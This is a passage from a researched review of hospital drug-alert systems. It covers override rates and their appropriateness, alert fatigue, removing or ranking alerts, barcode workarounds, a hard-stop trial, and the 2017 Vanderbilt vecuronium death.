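
A pharmacist or doctor usually judges whether an override was right by reading the patient's chart afterwards and applying criteria the research team wrote for each type of alert. Two people often judge the same cases separately, and researchers report their agreement as kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Poly and colleagues found kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, which is very good for this kind of judgment.

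One study in the review covered about two million outpatient drug orders from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 52.6%. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate (inter-rater kappa 0.89). The share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined interaction alerts over the same three years at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many unimportant warnings, and prescribers overrode 60% of those that remained. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. A doctor and a pharmacist screened these 496 cases and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. Because the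 sample came from the heaviest overriders, this figure does not describe the average prescriber.

The researchers then checked whether the prescribers had done what they said they would. The system required a reason for each override, and the most common was "will monitor as recommended". Among 121 appropriate overrides with that reason, the charts showed the monitoring in only 43. Across all reasons, prescribers carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate cases. So only 43% of the original 496 overrides were both appropriate when made and followed by the intended action. The study's kappa of 0.84 measures agreement on this second step, in which a doctor rechecked 80 of the charts that a pharmacist had read, and not the reliability of the initial screening.

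These two studies also show how much the results depend on the criteria. Reviewers judged 12% of interaction alert overrides appropriate in the outpatient study, compared with 68.2% in the Harvard study. Differences in the alerts and the sampling may explain some of the gap, but much also depends on whether the clinician must have done the promised blood test for the override to count as appropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the appropriate share for interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. A high kappa means that two reviewers applied the same rules in the same way, but another team with stricter rules could agree just as well and reach a very different figure.

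Whether overrides are appropriate also depends on local conditions. In Riyadh, two pharmacists judged 79% of 307 overrides appropriate, with a kappa of 0.71 in the pilot. Overrides of allergy alerts were less often appropriate there. Alsaidan and colleagues classed only 23 of 37 as appropriate, and 16 of 37 when the allergy was newly recorded. These samples are small, but they are a good reason not to assume that allergy alerts are safe to ignore just because American reviewers found most overrides of them sensible.

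### Harm after overrides in intensive care

Judging an override appropriate does not show whether it harmed anyone, so researchers at the Brigham followed patients in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017, in a study included in Poly and colleagues' review. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two clinical pharmacists independently judged 2,448 of the overrides and found 81.6% appropriate (kappa 0.89).

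In 1,636 of these cases the patient received the drug. The researchers looked for injuries that matched the warning, without telling the people assessing harm whether the override had been judged appropriate. They found 56 definite or possible injuries. The rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

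This is some of the best evidence that the reviewers' judgments reflect real risks to patients. But in 52 of the 56 cases, something other than the drug could have caused the injury. The most common injury was a change on a heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm, which other studies might not have counted as an injury. One patient whose tracing was already abnormal had a cardiac arrest after an override and later died, and the drugs may have contributed. The study was observational, so it can't show that obeying the alerts would have prevented these events.

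The same study suggests that override rates are a poor way to rank alerts. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but reviewers judged just 14.3% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, many of which were about routine doses of potassium or magnesium, and reviewers found that 87.5% of the overrides they assessed were appropriate. The 14.3% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 21 overrides, but the pattern makes sense. If clinicians accept nearly every alert of a useful type, the few they override may well be mistakes.

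### Are clinicians simply careless?

A 90% override rate doesn't prove that doctors ignore safety warnings, even though the warnings describe known dangers. In the worked example, the perfect clinician overrides more than nine in ten alerts. The appropriateness studies also suggest that doctors are paying attention, but they are weaker evidence, because even random clicking produces mostly correct overrides when most alerts are false.

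A better test is whether clinicians treat good and bad alerts differently, and in some places they do. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that when a patient had already taken a drug, the odds that the clinician accepted an interaction alert about it were 0.03 times the odds for other patients, as one would expect of clinicians who know their patients. Yoo and colleagues found that doctors in Seoul overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 68.6% for the least urgent. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than residents did, which is evidence against the idea that experts are too confident to read them.

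In other places, there is little sign that prescribers distinguish valid alerts from false ones. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9%. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, so many of the alerts were probably false. But prescribers also overrode 98.8% of alerts when the hospital had no record of the patient receiving the drug, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Some doctors there told the researchers that they could anticipate these alerts and picked a meaningless reason to get past them.

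It is even harder to believe that clinicians read the Brigham's kidney alerts carefully. Over one year they overrode all 37,100 alerts that advised a different dose and all 5,095 that advised avoiding a drug. According to the trade site EHRIntelligence, reviewers judged only 12.5% of the dose alerts appropriate, and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. The second figure is less reassuring when compared with the bottom row of the table above. If the reviewed sample was typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 3,500 dose alerts that year. Across their samples of both kinds of alert, the reviewers found five injuries, four of them after inappropriate overrides.

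The charge of carelessness is partly right about behaviour at some hospitals, but the override rate doesn't prove it, because frequent false alerts explain the rate at least as well. The stronger evidence against clinicians comes from the Harvard practices, where the alerts were better and doctors still skipped most of the monitoring they had promised. Even there, a test might be missing because the clinic was busy or the patient never came back.

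The reasons clinicians enter for overriding alerts are no substitute for reading the chart. In Riyadh, clinicians chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides. Of the entries they typed instead, 68% were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

### What to measure alongside the override rate

Override rates are still worth collecting because they are easy to collect and can help a hospital decide which alerts to investigate first. A sudden jump can reveal a broken rule or a bad software update. A rate near 100% shows that an alert is changing almost nothing, whether the fault lies with the alert or its readers.

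The override rate makes a poor target, however. Van der Sijs mentions a proposal that hospitals keep it below 40% and notes that the proponents did not explain the figure. For careful clinicians to meet that target, at least 60% of alerts would have to justify changing the order. The hospital in the worked example could achieve this by cutting false alerts from 990 to 60 while still catching 90 dangerous orders, which would be a great improvement. But it could also flag only 30 dangerous orders and 20 safe ones. A perfect clinician would again override 40% of alerts, and 70 dangerous orders would pass without a warning.

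A hospital needs to count both the dangerous orders that clinicians let through despite an alert and those that the system never flagged. Alert logs don't include the second group, so the hospital has to find them by reviewing a sample of orders that produced no alert or by tracing patients' injuries back to the orders that caused them.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also needs a comparison, so reviewers should judge accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. The hospital can then calculate what share of the correct alerts clinicians overrode. In the example, that share is 0% for the perfect clinician and about 92% for the one who clicks at random, although their override rates are identical. The criteria should also state whether an override counts as appropriate when the clinician promises to monitor the patient but nobody does.

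Measuring the burden on staff also requires the number of alerts per 100 orders and the time each alert takes. The worked example has 10.8 alerts per 100 orders, close to the 13.75 in Seoul. If each alert takes ten seconds, the 1,080 alerts take three hours of clinicians' time, or two minutes for each of the 90 dangerous orders flagged. At the Riyadh inpatient rate, ten seconds per alert would add more than half a minute to the average order.

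These measures don't show whether patients are better off, and there is little evidence on that question. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) included only randomized trials and prospective studies with a control group, and found eight, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). The odds of harmful interactions fell slightly, but the result was compatible with no effect or an increase (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34).

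*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is a more favourable review, in which most of the studies that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. But it covered many types of alert, including kidney-dosing alerts with strong results, and included studies with weaker designs. Both reviews can be right if some kinds of alert help patients and the average interaction alert does little. A hospital that lowers its override rate for interaction alerts may therefore change many prescriptions without preventing a measurable number of injuries.

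## Why does attention to alerts fade, and what restores it?

Hospitals and researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses caused by exposure to too many alerts or to poor ones, but few say how they would recognize it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

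Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other influences. They have not yet tested this measure, but it improves on the override rate, which can be high from the first day even for an attentive clinician.

The measure has the same weakness as the share of overrides judged appropriate. If nine in ten alerts are false, it can stay above 90% even when a doctor goes from acting on nine in ten valid alerts to acting on three in ten. To detect alert fatigue, a hospital therefore has to track responses to valid alerts separately.

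### Overload, desensitization and discounting

Fading attention has three main explanations. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort. The second is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect through repetition, much as people stop noticing a ticking clock. The third is discounting, in which clinicians learn how often alerts are right and respond accordingly.

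Discounting can be rational. Stopping to read an alert is worthwhile when

p × B > c

where p is the chance that the alert is valid, B is the benefit of catching the problem, and c is the cost of the interruption. If clinicians can't tell good alerts from bad ones without reading them, p is the positive predictive value of the whole system, so a flood of poor alerts can make it not worth reading an excellent one. But the clinician pays most of the cost while the patient gets most of the benefit, so clinicians may stop reading too soon.

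The table shows what each explanation predicts about the share of valid alerts that clinicians act on.

| Explanation | A new, accurate alert, followed over time | Twice as many alerts, same share valid | Same number of alerts, larger share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Steady | Falls at once | Little change |
| Desensitization | High at first, then falls | Falls if the same alerts repeat more often | Little change |
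| Discounting | Steady, or rises as trust grows | Little change | Rises gradually |

An experiment could vary the number and accuracy of alerts separately. The two rarely vary separately in ordinary hospital data, because a hospital that adds alerts usually adds mostly false ones.

### A test with 112 clinicians

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the first two explanations with records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses who can diagnose and prescribe) from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

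The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. The results for drug alerts were in the same direction but less certain, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had little room to fall.

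The researchers tested for desensitization by following six reminders that the network introduced during the study. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a fall. Many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

Ancker and colleagues concluded that their data supported overload and not desensitization, but the 30% drop in acceptance per additional reminder is weaker evidence for overload than it seems. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians act on a fixed number of reminders per visit, however many appear, going from 3.2 to 4.2 lowers the acceptance rate by 24%, which is well within the study's confidence interval. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload predicts, although this may be because their patients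 were sicker.

The finding about repeats fits discounting at least as well as overload. The researchers couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, as one would expect if they had already made the decision and learned nothing from being asked again.

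Six reminders are also too few to rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. But doctors may tire of requests to help with research sooner than of warnings about their own patients.

### What doctors saw over the previous 90 days

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, separated the alerts that competed for a doctor's attention during a visit from those the doctor had seen over the previous 90 days. They studied one alert at UCLA Health that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The alert did not interrupt the doctor, and it fired during 55,649 visits with 418 doctors. The researchers counted a click on any option in the alert as a response.

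After adjustment for differences among doctors and among patients, doctors who had seen fewer than 125 alerts in the previous 90 days responded 39% of the time. The rate was 42% for doctors who had seen 125 to 333 alerts, 32% for 334 to 720, and 20% for more than 720. Competing alerts in the same visit mattered less, with doctors responding 35% of the time when there were none and 30% when there were three or more.

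In June 2019 the average number of competing alerts doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit. If overload were the cause, the response rate should have dropped immediately, but it declined gradually over many months. This fits better with doctors learning to expect little from alerts in general. However, the researchers did not adjust for the date, so other changes over those years could explain part of the decline. Doctors could also treat a patient's depression without clicking anything in the alert.

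The number of messages probably also matters in itself. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which clinicians and others received public health messages by email, fax or text. Each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering the content by 41%.

Some clinicians say directly that they discount alerts. One at the Brigham told Khan and Schnipper, speaking of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don’t think I’ve ever caught new sepsis because of it." In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. A survey asking staff whether they feel tired of alerts would miss that person, who has stopped paying attention altogether.

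The evidence best supports a mixture of overload and discounting. Cutting the number of alerts should relieve overload at once, but clinicians who have stopped trusting a system need time to discover that it has improved.

### How alerts feel in a ten-minute appointment

*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' experiences, five of them from the United Kingdom. One doctor described a screen with "a box here, a box there, a box everywhere" and admitted not seeing everything on it. Another compared a pop-up to somebody bursting through the door during a consultation.

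Some ignored reminders were correct and relevant. One doctor described working through three or four of six or seven reminders, then skipping one about blood thinners that would have taken another five or ten minutes. The doctor had run out of time, so a more accurate reminder would not have helped. Ancker and colleagues could not have detected this minute-to-minute pressure because they measured workload by the year.

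Doctors also valued reminders. One was glad of a prompt about missed tests for a patient with diabetes, whose care can involve 17 separate tasks. Another thought that even an alert dismissed at once makes the doctor think for a millisecond. Several wanted colours to show how serious a warning was, and advice tailored to the patient.

### Removing alerts

Removing false alerts raises the acceptance rate even if nobody pays more attention, because the remaining alerts are better on average. *Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015) describes a children's hospital project that switched off irrelevant interaction rules in three rounds. Pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues. If the hospital had removed half of all alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding every one of those, the rate would have fallen by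 the same amount without any change in attention.

The same problem affects a larger removal of alerts at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. In January 2014 the hospital stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of alerts accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

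The researchers looked at orders that triggered only one alert to see which alerts people were responding to. Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the first figure includes intermediate and severe alerts, while the second includes only severe ones. The same rise would appear if staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones. Alerts about duplicate drugs and allergies are a better test because the hospital had not changed them. Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, so removing the intermediate interaction alerts did not free up attention for other warnings.

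Results at the Brigham were more encouraging. In March 2016 it stopped showing its least severe interaction alerts to outpatient clinicians, which cut interruptive interaction alerts by half. Over the next six months, acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe interaction alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle level. Each figure covers a single severity level, so the rise did not come from dropping the lowest level out of an average. But the gain was small, and clinicians still overrode almost nine in ten of the most severe alerts. Neither hospital measured whether patients had fewer injuries.

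### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can also keep its alerts but make the serious ones look and behave differently. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the other. The 100% figure doesn't measure attention, because those alerts were hard stops, which clinicians could not override. At the middle level, where they could override, they accepted 29% of alerts with ranking and 10% without.

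Until 2015, the Brigham's record system handled drug interaction alerts according to severity. It blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted clinicians for the middle level and displayed the rest passively. The system that replaced it interrupted clinicians at every level and let them dismiss several alerts with one click. For outpatients, interaction alerts that interrupted clinicians rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance of middle-level alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

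The new system used a longer list of interactions, but acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For warfarin and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. The loss of ranking is one possible cause, and the timing of the alerts is another. The old software showed alerts as soon as the clinician picked a drug, while the new software showed them only when the clinician signed the order. By then, the clinician has written the order and may be reluctant to start again. These comparisons show changes in acceptance but provide no evidence about injuries.

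### Fitting alerts to the patient and the setting

The strongest evidence that redesign can help patients comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker (2023), in *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*, found that 40% of the interactions assessed for the project were not clinically relevant in intensive care, where staff monitor patients continuously and can catch many problems early. The units then switched to alerts for high-risk combinations only. Researchers randomized the order of the switch so they could compare units that had changed with units still waiting.

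Among 9,887 patients, the switch reduced the rate at which staff gave high-risk drug combinations by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Bakker also reports better monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care, and a review, *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, repeats both findings. Shorter stays are a benefit to patients, which most studies of alert redesign don't demonstrate. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four received them for the first time during the trial, so the 12% combines the effect of improving alerts with the effect of introducing them.

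Software can go further and check each patient's own data. A rule might warn about two drugs that both raise potassium only when the patient's potassium is already high. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis took this approach. According to Physician's Weekly (2019), an advisory group from several professions used alert records and staff opinions of the alerts' clinical value to decide which alerts to suppress and which to make sensitive to context. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports that interruptive interaction alerts fell by 40%. This reduced the burden on staff, but it doesn't by itself show that prescribing improved or that patients were safer.

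AI might do some of this filtering. The review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* covers models that predict how doctors will respond to an alert. A hospital could use such a model to hide the alerts that doctors would override anyway. But the model would learn doctors' mistakes along with their good judgment. If it were trained on the Brigham's kidney alerts, which clinicians overrode every time, it would hide all of them, including those that reviewers thought clinicians should have followed.

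### Changing who sees an alert, and whether it interrupts

There is less evidence about sending alerts to different people. In the New York health centres, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors accepted 0.2%. After adjustment, nurse practitioners were 4.6 times as likely to accept one (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 12.1). Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have less training in pharmacology and so find the advice more useful. But nobody moved alerts from one group to the other or checked whether the accepted alerts were correct.

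Passive alerts don't interrupt clinicians, but they can still be ignored. At UCLA, doctors with the heaviest recent exposure to alerts were about half as likely to respond to a passive depression alert as those with the lightest. Murad and colleagues suggest having the software hold back low-priority alerts when they would compete with more important ones. Their results suggest that this would help most with doctors who have had moderate recent exposure. For those who had seen the most alerts, the number of competing alerts in a visit made no detectable difference, perhaps because they were already ignoring most of them.

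### What happens to patients when alerts disappear?

Removing alerts will almost certainly allow some harm, because even poor alerts are sometimes right. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, staff erased 398 orders in response to a lone interaction alert in the five months before the change, and 175 in the five months after. Nobody knows how many of the other 223 would have hurt a patient. An overridden alert may still help by prompting the clinician to watch the patient more closely, but the skipped monitoring at the Harvard practices suggests that clinicians often don't.

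It is also hard to tell which alerts are safe to remove. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) analysed a month of overrides at a hospital, interviewed 18 doctors and six pharmacists about what to switch off, and found few opportunities to switch alerts off safely. The Johns Hopkins paper describes a study of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Restricting alerts to the most obvious of these drugs would have caught fewer than half of the patients at risk, and the remaining alerts would have been right no more often than before.

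But a hospital loses little by removing alerts that clinicians almost never follow. The Brigham's gain of 3.6 percentage points means clinicians would heed 36 more of every 1,000 valid warnings at the highest level. If clinicians had been accepting 5% of the hidden alerts, the hospital would have to hide 720 valid ones to lose 36 accepted warnings, and those would concern less severe interactions.

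Few hospitals have reported what happened to patients after alerts were removed. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, reports two patient safety events during the St. Jude study, but it was unclear whether they harmed anyone or how many had occurred in a similar period before. In the Dutch trial, patients received fewer dangerous drug combinations after the switch to selective alerts, which is the best evidence against the fear that removing alerts makes care more dangerous. But the researchers counted only combinations on their own high-risk list, so the main result would not have included an injury from any other interaction.

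Rare injuries are hard to rule out, even by reviewing every chart. Staff at Johns Hopkins Bayview saw about 14,800 fewer lone interaction alerts in the five months after the change. If reviewers had read the chart for each missing alert and found no injuries, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 3 in 14,800, because when no events are found, the upper 95% confidence limit is about three divided by the number of cases.

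Concerns about liability give vendors their own reason to keep weak alerts. A project report published by AHRQ (2023) attributes the lack of meaningful interaction alerts in most commercial systems to these concerns. A patient injured after the system gave no warning can blame the vendor for omitting it, but if the doctor overlooked a warning among hundreds of others, the injury looks like the doctor's mistake.

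A hospital can limit the risk of removing alerts by doing so in stages. It can hide an alert on one ward while the software still records when it would have appeared, so reviewers can check what happened to those patients. *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024), a study at three Australian hospitals whose electronic prescribing had no interaction alerts, separately counted potential interactions, interactions that could harm the particular patient, and actual harm. The same categories would suit a hospital's review of hidden alerts. A hospital that counts only potential interactions will treat every hidden alert as a missed chance to prevent injury.

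## What do workarounds reveal, and what happens when software forces compliance?

Clinicians can click past most alerts. When software demands more, some find a workaround, an unofficial way of getting work done that bypasses the software's intended steps. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites earlier research that described 42 types of workaround in computerized order entry alone. Workarounds show where the software doesn't fit the work, and some also remove the protection the hospital bought the software to provide.

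### Four ways round the software

The simplest workaround is to give a false reason. The Alabama doctors who picked a meaningless reason to get past allergy alerts did this, and their entries are useless for improving those alerts.

Nurses can also satisfy a barcode check without going near the patient. In barcode drug administration, a nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the order. A nurse who keeps a spare copy of the wristband's barcode can scan that instead.

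Some staff keep notes outside the record. A nurse might copy the morning's doses onto a sheet of paper because the computer is awkward to carry, but the sheet won't change if a doctor later cancels a drug. A handwritten label can also hide an error. In the Vanderbilt case described below, the nurse wrote the name of the intended drug on a plastic bag that held a different one, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

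Finally, staff can turn an emergency function into a routine one. Many hospitals keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. An override, meant for cases where a delay would be dangerous, lets a nurse take the drug before that review. If nurses override whenever the pharmacy is slow, many ordinary orders miss the review, and real emergencies no longer stand out in the cabinet's records.

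### Barcodes on doorjambs and belt rings

The most detailed early study of workarounds is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, by Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008). They studied a Midwestern teaching hospital and a group of four East Coast hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Because staff tend to hide workarounds, they combined five methods: watching and shadowing nurses, interviewing staff and managers, attending meetings about the system, joining a formal exercise to predict how it could fail, and analysing a month of override logs.

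The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did the steps in the wrong order, recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed or added a step. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, supply rooms, clipboards and their own belt rings, and some wore several on a sleeve. Others carried drugs they had already scanned for several patients at once.

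The researchers also listed 31 probable causes, and few had much to do with careless nurses. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Carts were too big for the rooms, so nurses left them in the hallway, where they couldn't see a warning on the screen. Some scanners beeped for both good and bad scans. On some drugs, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Problems with the technology and with how the hospital organized its work contributed to all 15 types of workaround.

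The logs covered 307,698 drug administrations at the four East Coast hospitals in December 2005. Nurses overrode 10.3% of the drug checks and 4.2% of the patient checks. The most common reason for overriding a patient check was a missing or unreadable wristband, which accounted for 3,631 of 6,035 overrides. In about 24,600 of the 31,772 drug overrides, staff reported only that the scan had failed, not whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

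The same systems also caught many errors. Over a later year at those hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch alerts, or nearly four per 1,000 checks. At that rate, working scans might have caught very roughly 120 mismatches among December's drug overrides, although nurses may have spotted some by eye.

Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm, so they could not tell which workarounds injured patients. They probably also undercounted workarounds, because the nurses knew someone was watching and some workarounds may have become accepted practice before the researchers arrived. Many of the causes have lasted. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still lists unusable barcodes, unreliable networks and interruptions.

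### Repairing a bad design or removing a protection

Koppel and colleagues accept that a workaround can be good, neutral or dangerous for patients. A nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to fix a dead scanner may be making the right choice. To judge a workaround, a hospital needs to know what the skipped step protected against and whether anything else still does so.

| Workaround | Problem it solves | Protection at risk |
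|---|---|---|
| Overriding to give two 20 mg tablets when the scanner accepts only one 40 mg tablet | The pharmacy's supply doesn't match the order | Little, if the nurse reads both labels |
| Scanning one packet twice for a two-tablet dose | Saves time | Confirmation that the second tablet is the same drug and strength |
| Scanning a copy of the wristband at the door | The cart doesn't fit in the room, or the patient is asleep | Confirmation that the right patient gets the drug |
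| Recording a drug as given before the patient takes it | The software asks for the record straight after the scan | An accurate record if the patient refuses or vomits |
| Muting the alarm | Noise disturbs patients | Warning of a wrong drug or patient |

The first workaround compensates for a mismatch that the pharmacy should fix. The copied wristband is worse because the barcode on the doorjamb matches the order no matter who is in the bed. The software records a successful check even though the scan has not confirmed who the patient is.

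Most workarounds do some of both. The nurse at the door has a real problem because the cart is too large, and punishing the nurse won't fix that. But the hospital shouldn't accept the copied barcode as a solution either, since preventing wrong-patient errors is one of the system's main purposes.

### A randomized trial of a near-absolute block

If staff work around weak controls, a hospital may be tempted to build stronger ones. The best experiment on stronger controls, described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), took place at two hospitals in Philadelphia. It concerned one dangerous combination, warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which greatly increases the risk of bleeding.

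Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, nearly all junior doctors, to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already standard. In the other group, the software refused the order. The clinician could get past this near-hard stop by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians entered that reason only seven times, and Strom and Schinnar do not report whether it was true each time.

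The block changed prescribing. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the software would have shown an alert. The adjusted odds of reordering were 88% lower (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), although the share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by only about half, from 86.5% to 43%. Even with a near-absolute block, the effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily. At the end, the block still outperformed the phone calls.

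The researchers also checked every month for delayed treatment and found four cases in the intervention group. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The university's ethics board then stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had earlier questioned whether denying the block to the control group was ethical, because its members were so sure it would work.

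A review of the four patients' records found no clot or infection that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed. But the alerts involved only 52 patients in the intervention group, so about one in 13 had a delay. Strom and Schinnar give no matching count for the control group, where some treatment may also have been delayed.

The alert's wording may have contributed. It told a clinician with an urgent need for the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy. But a clinician trying to order warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic, which was poor advice if the patient needed both.

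The main result also counts some of the harm as success, because a doctor who gave up on a necessary order would be recorded as giving the desired response, just like one who dropped a dangerous order. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented. Suppose it kept 23 of the 52 patients off the combination, in line with the difference between the groups, and one in ten of them would otherwise have had a serious bleed. The block would then have prevented about two bleeds and delayed four treatments. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how bad each bleed and each delay would have been.

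Stopping the trial was defensible because the delays were real and the benefit to patients was unknown. Hard stops can still be justified, especially for orders that are almost never right, such as a dose that would be lethal for anyone. This combination is sometimes necessary, so a block on it needs a quick and obvious override, and someone has to check that patients who need the drug receive it.

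### The Vanderbilt death in 2017

A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows the opposite danger, software that is too easy to bypass. The timeline comes mainly from the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from an inspection for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets safety conditions for hospitals.

On December 26, 2017, a patient awaiting a scan asked for something for anxiety. A doctor ordered Versed (midazolam), a sedative. The order entered the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist verified it at 2:49. At 2:59 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, used the override on a dispensing cabinet and took out vecuronium, a drug nobody had ordered, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. Vaught injected it, and the patient died.

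Vaught had typed "VE" into the cabinet's search box without realizing that it listed Versed under its generic name, according to court documents described by GPB, a public broadcaster. The override gave access to many more drugs, and the same two letters brought up vecuronium. Vaught missed further clues. UF Health's (2022) review of the case notes that the drug was a powder, whereas Versed comes only as a liquid, and that the lid carried a warning about a paralysing agent. Vaught also left without monitoring the patient.

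The hospital's safeguards were weak too. It listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but had no specific precautions for nurses removing it by override, according to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*. CMS found that the hospital's policies gave no guidance on how to monitor patients after they received such drugs, and that its failures put all patients in immediate jeopardy. A hospital working group that first met in January 2018 took vecuronium off the override list.

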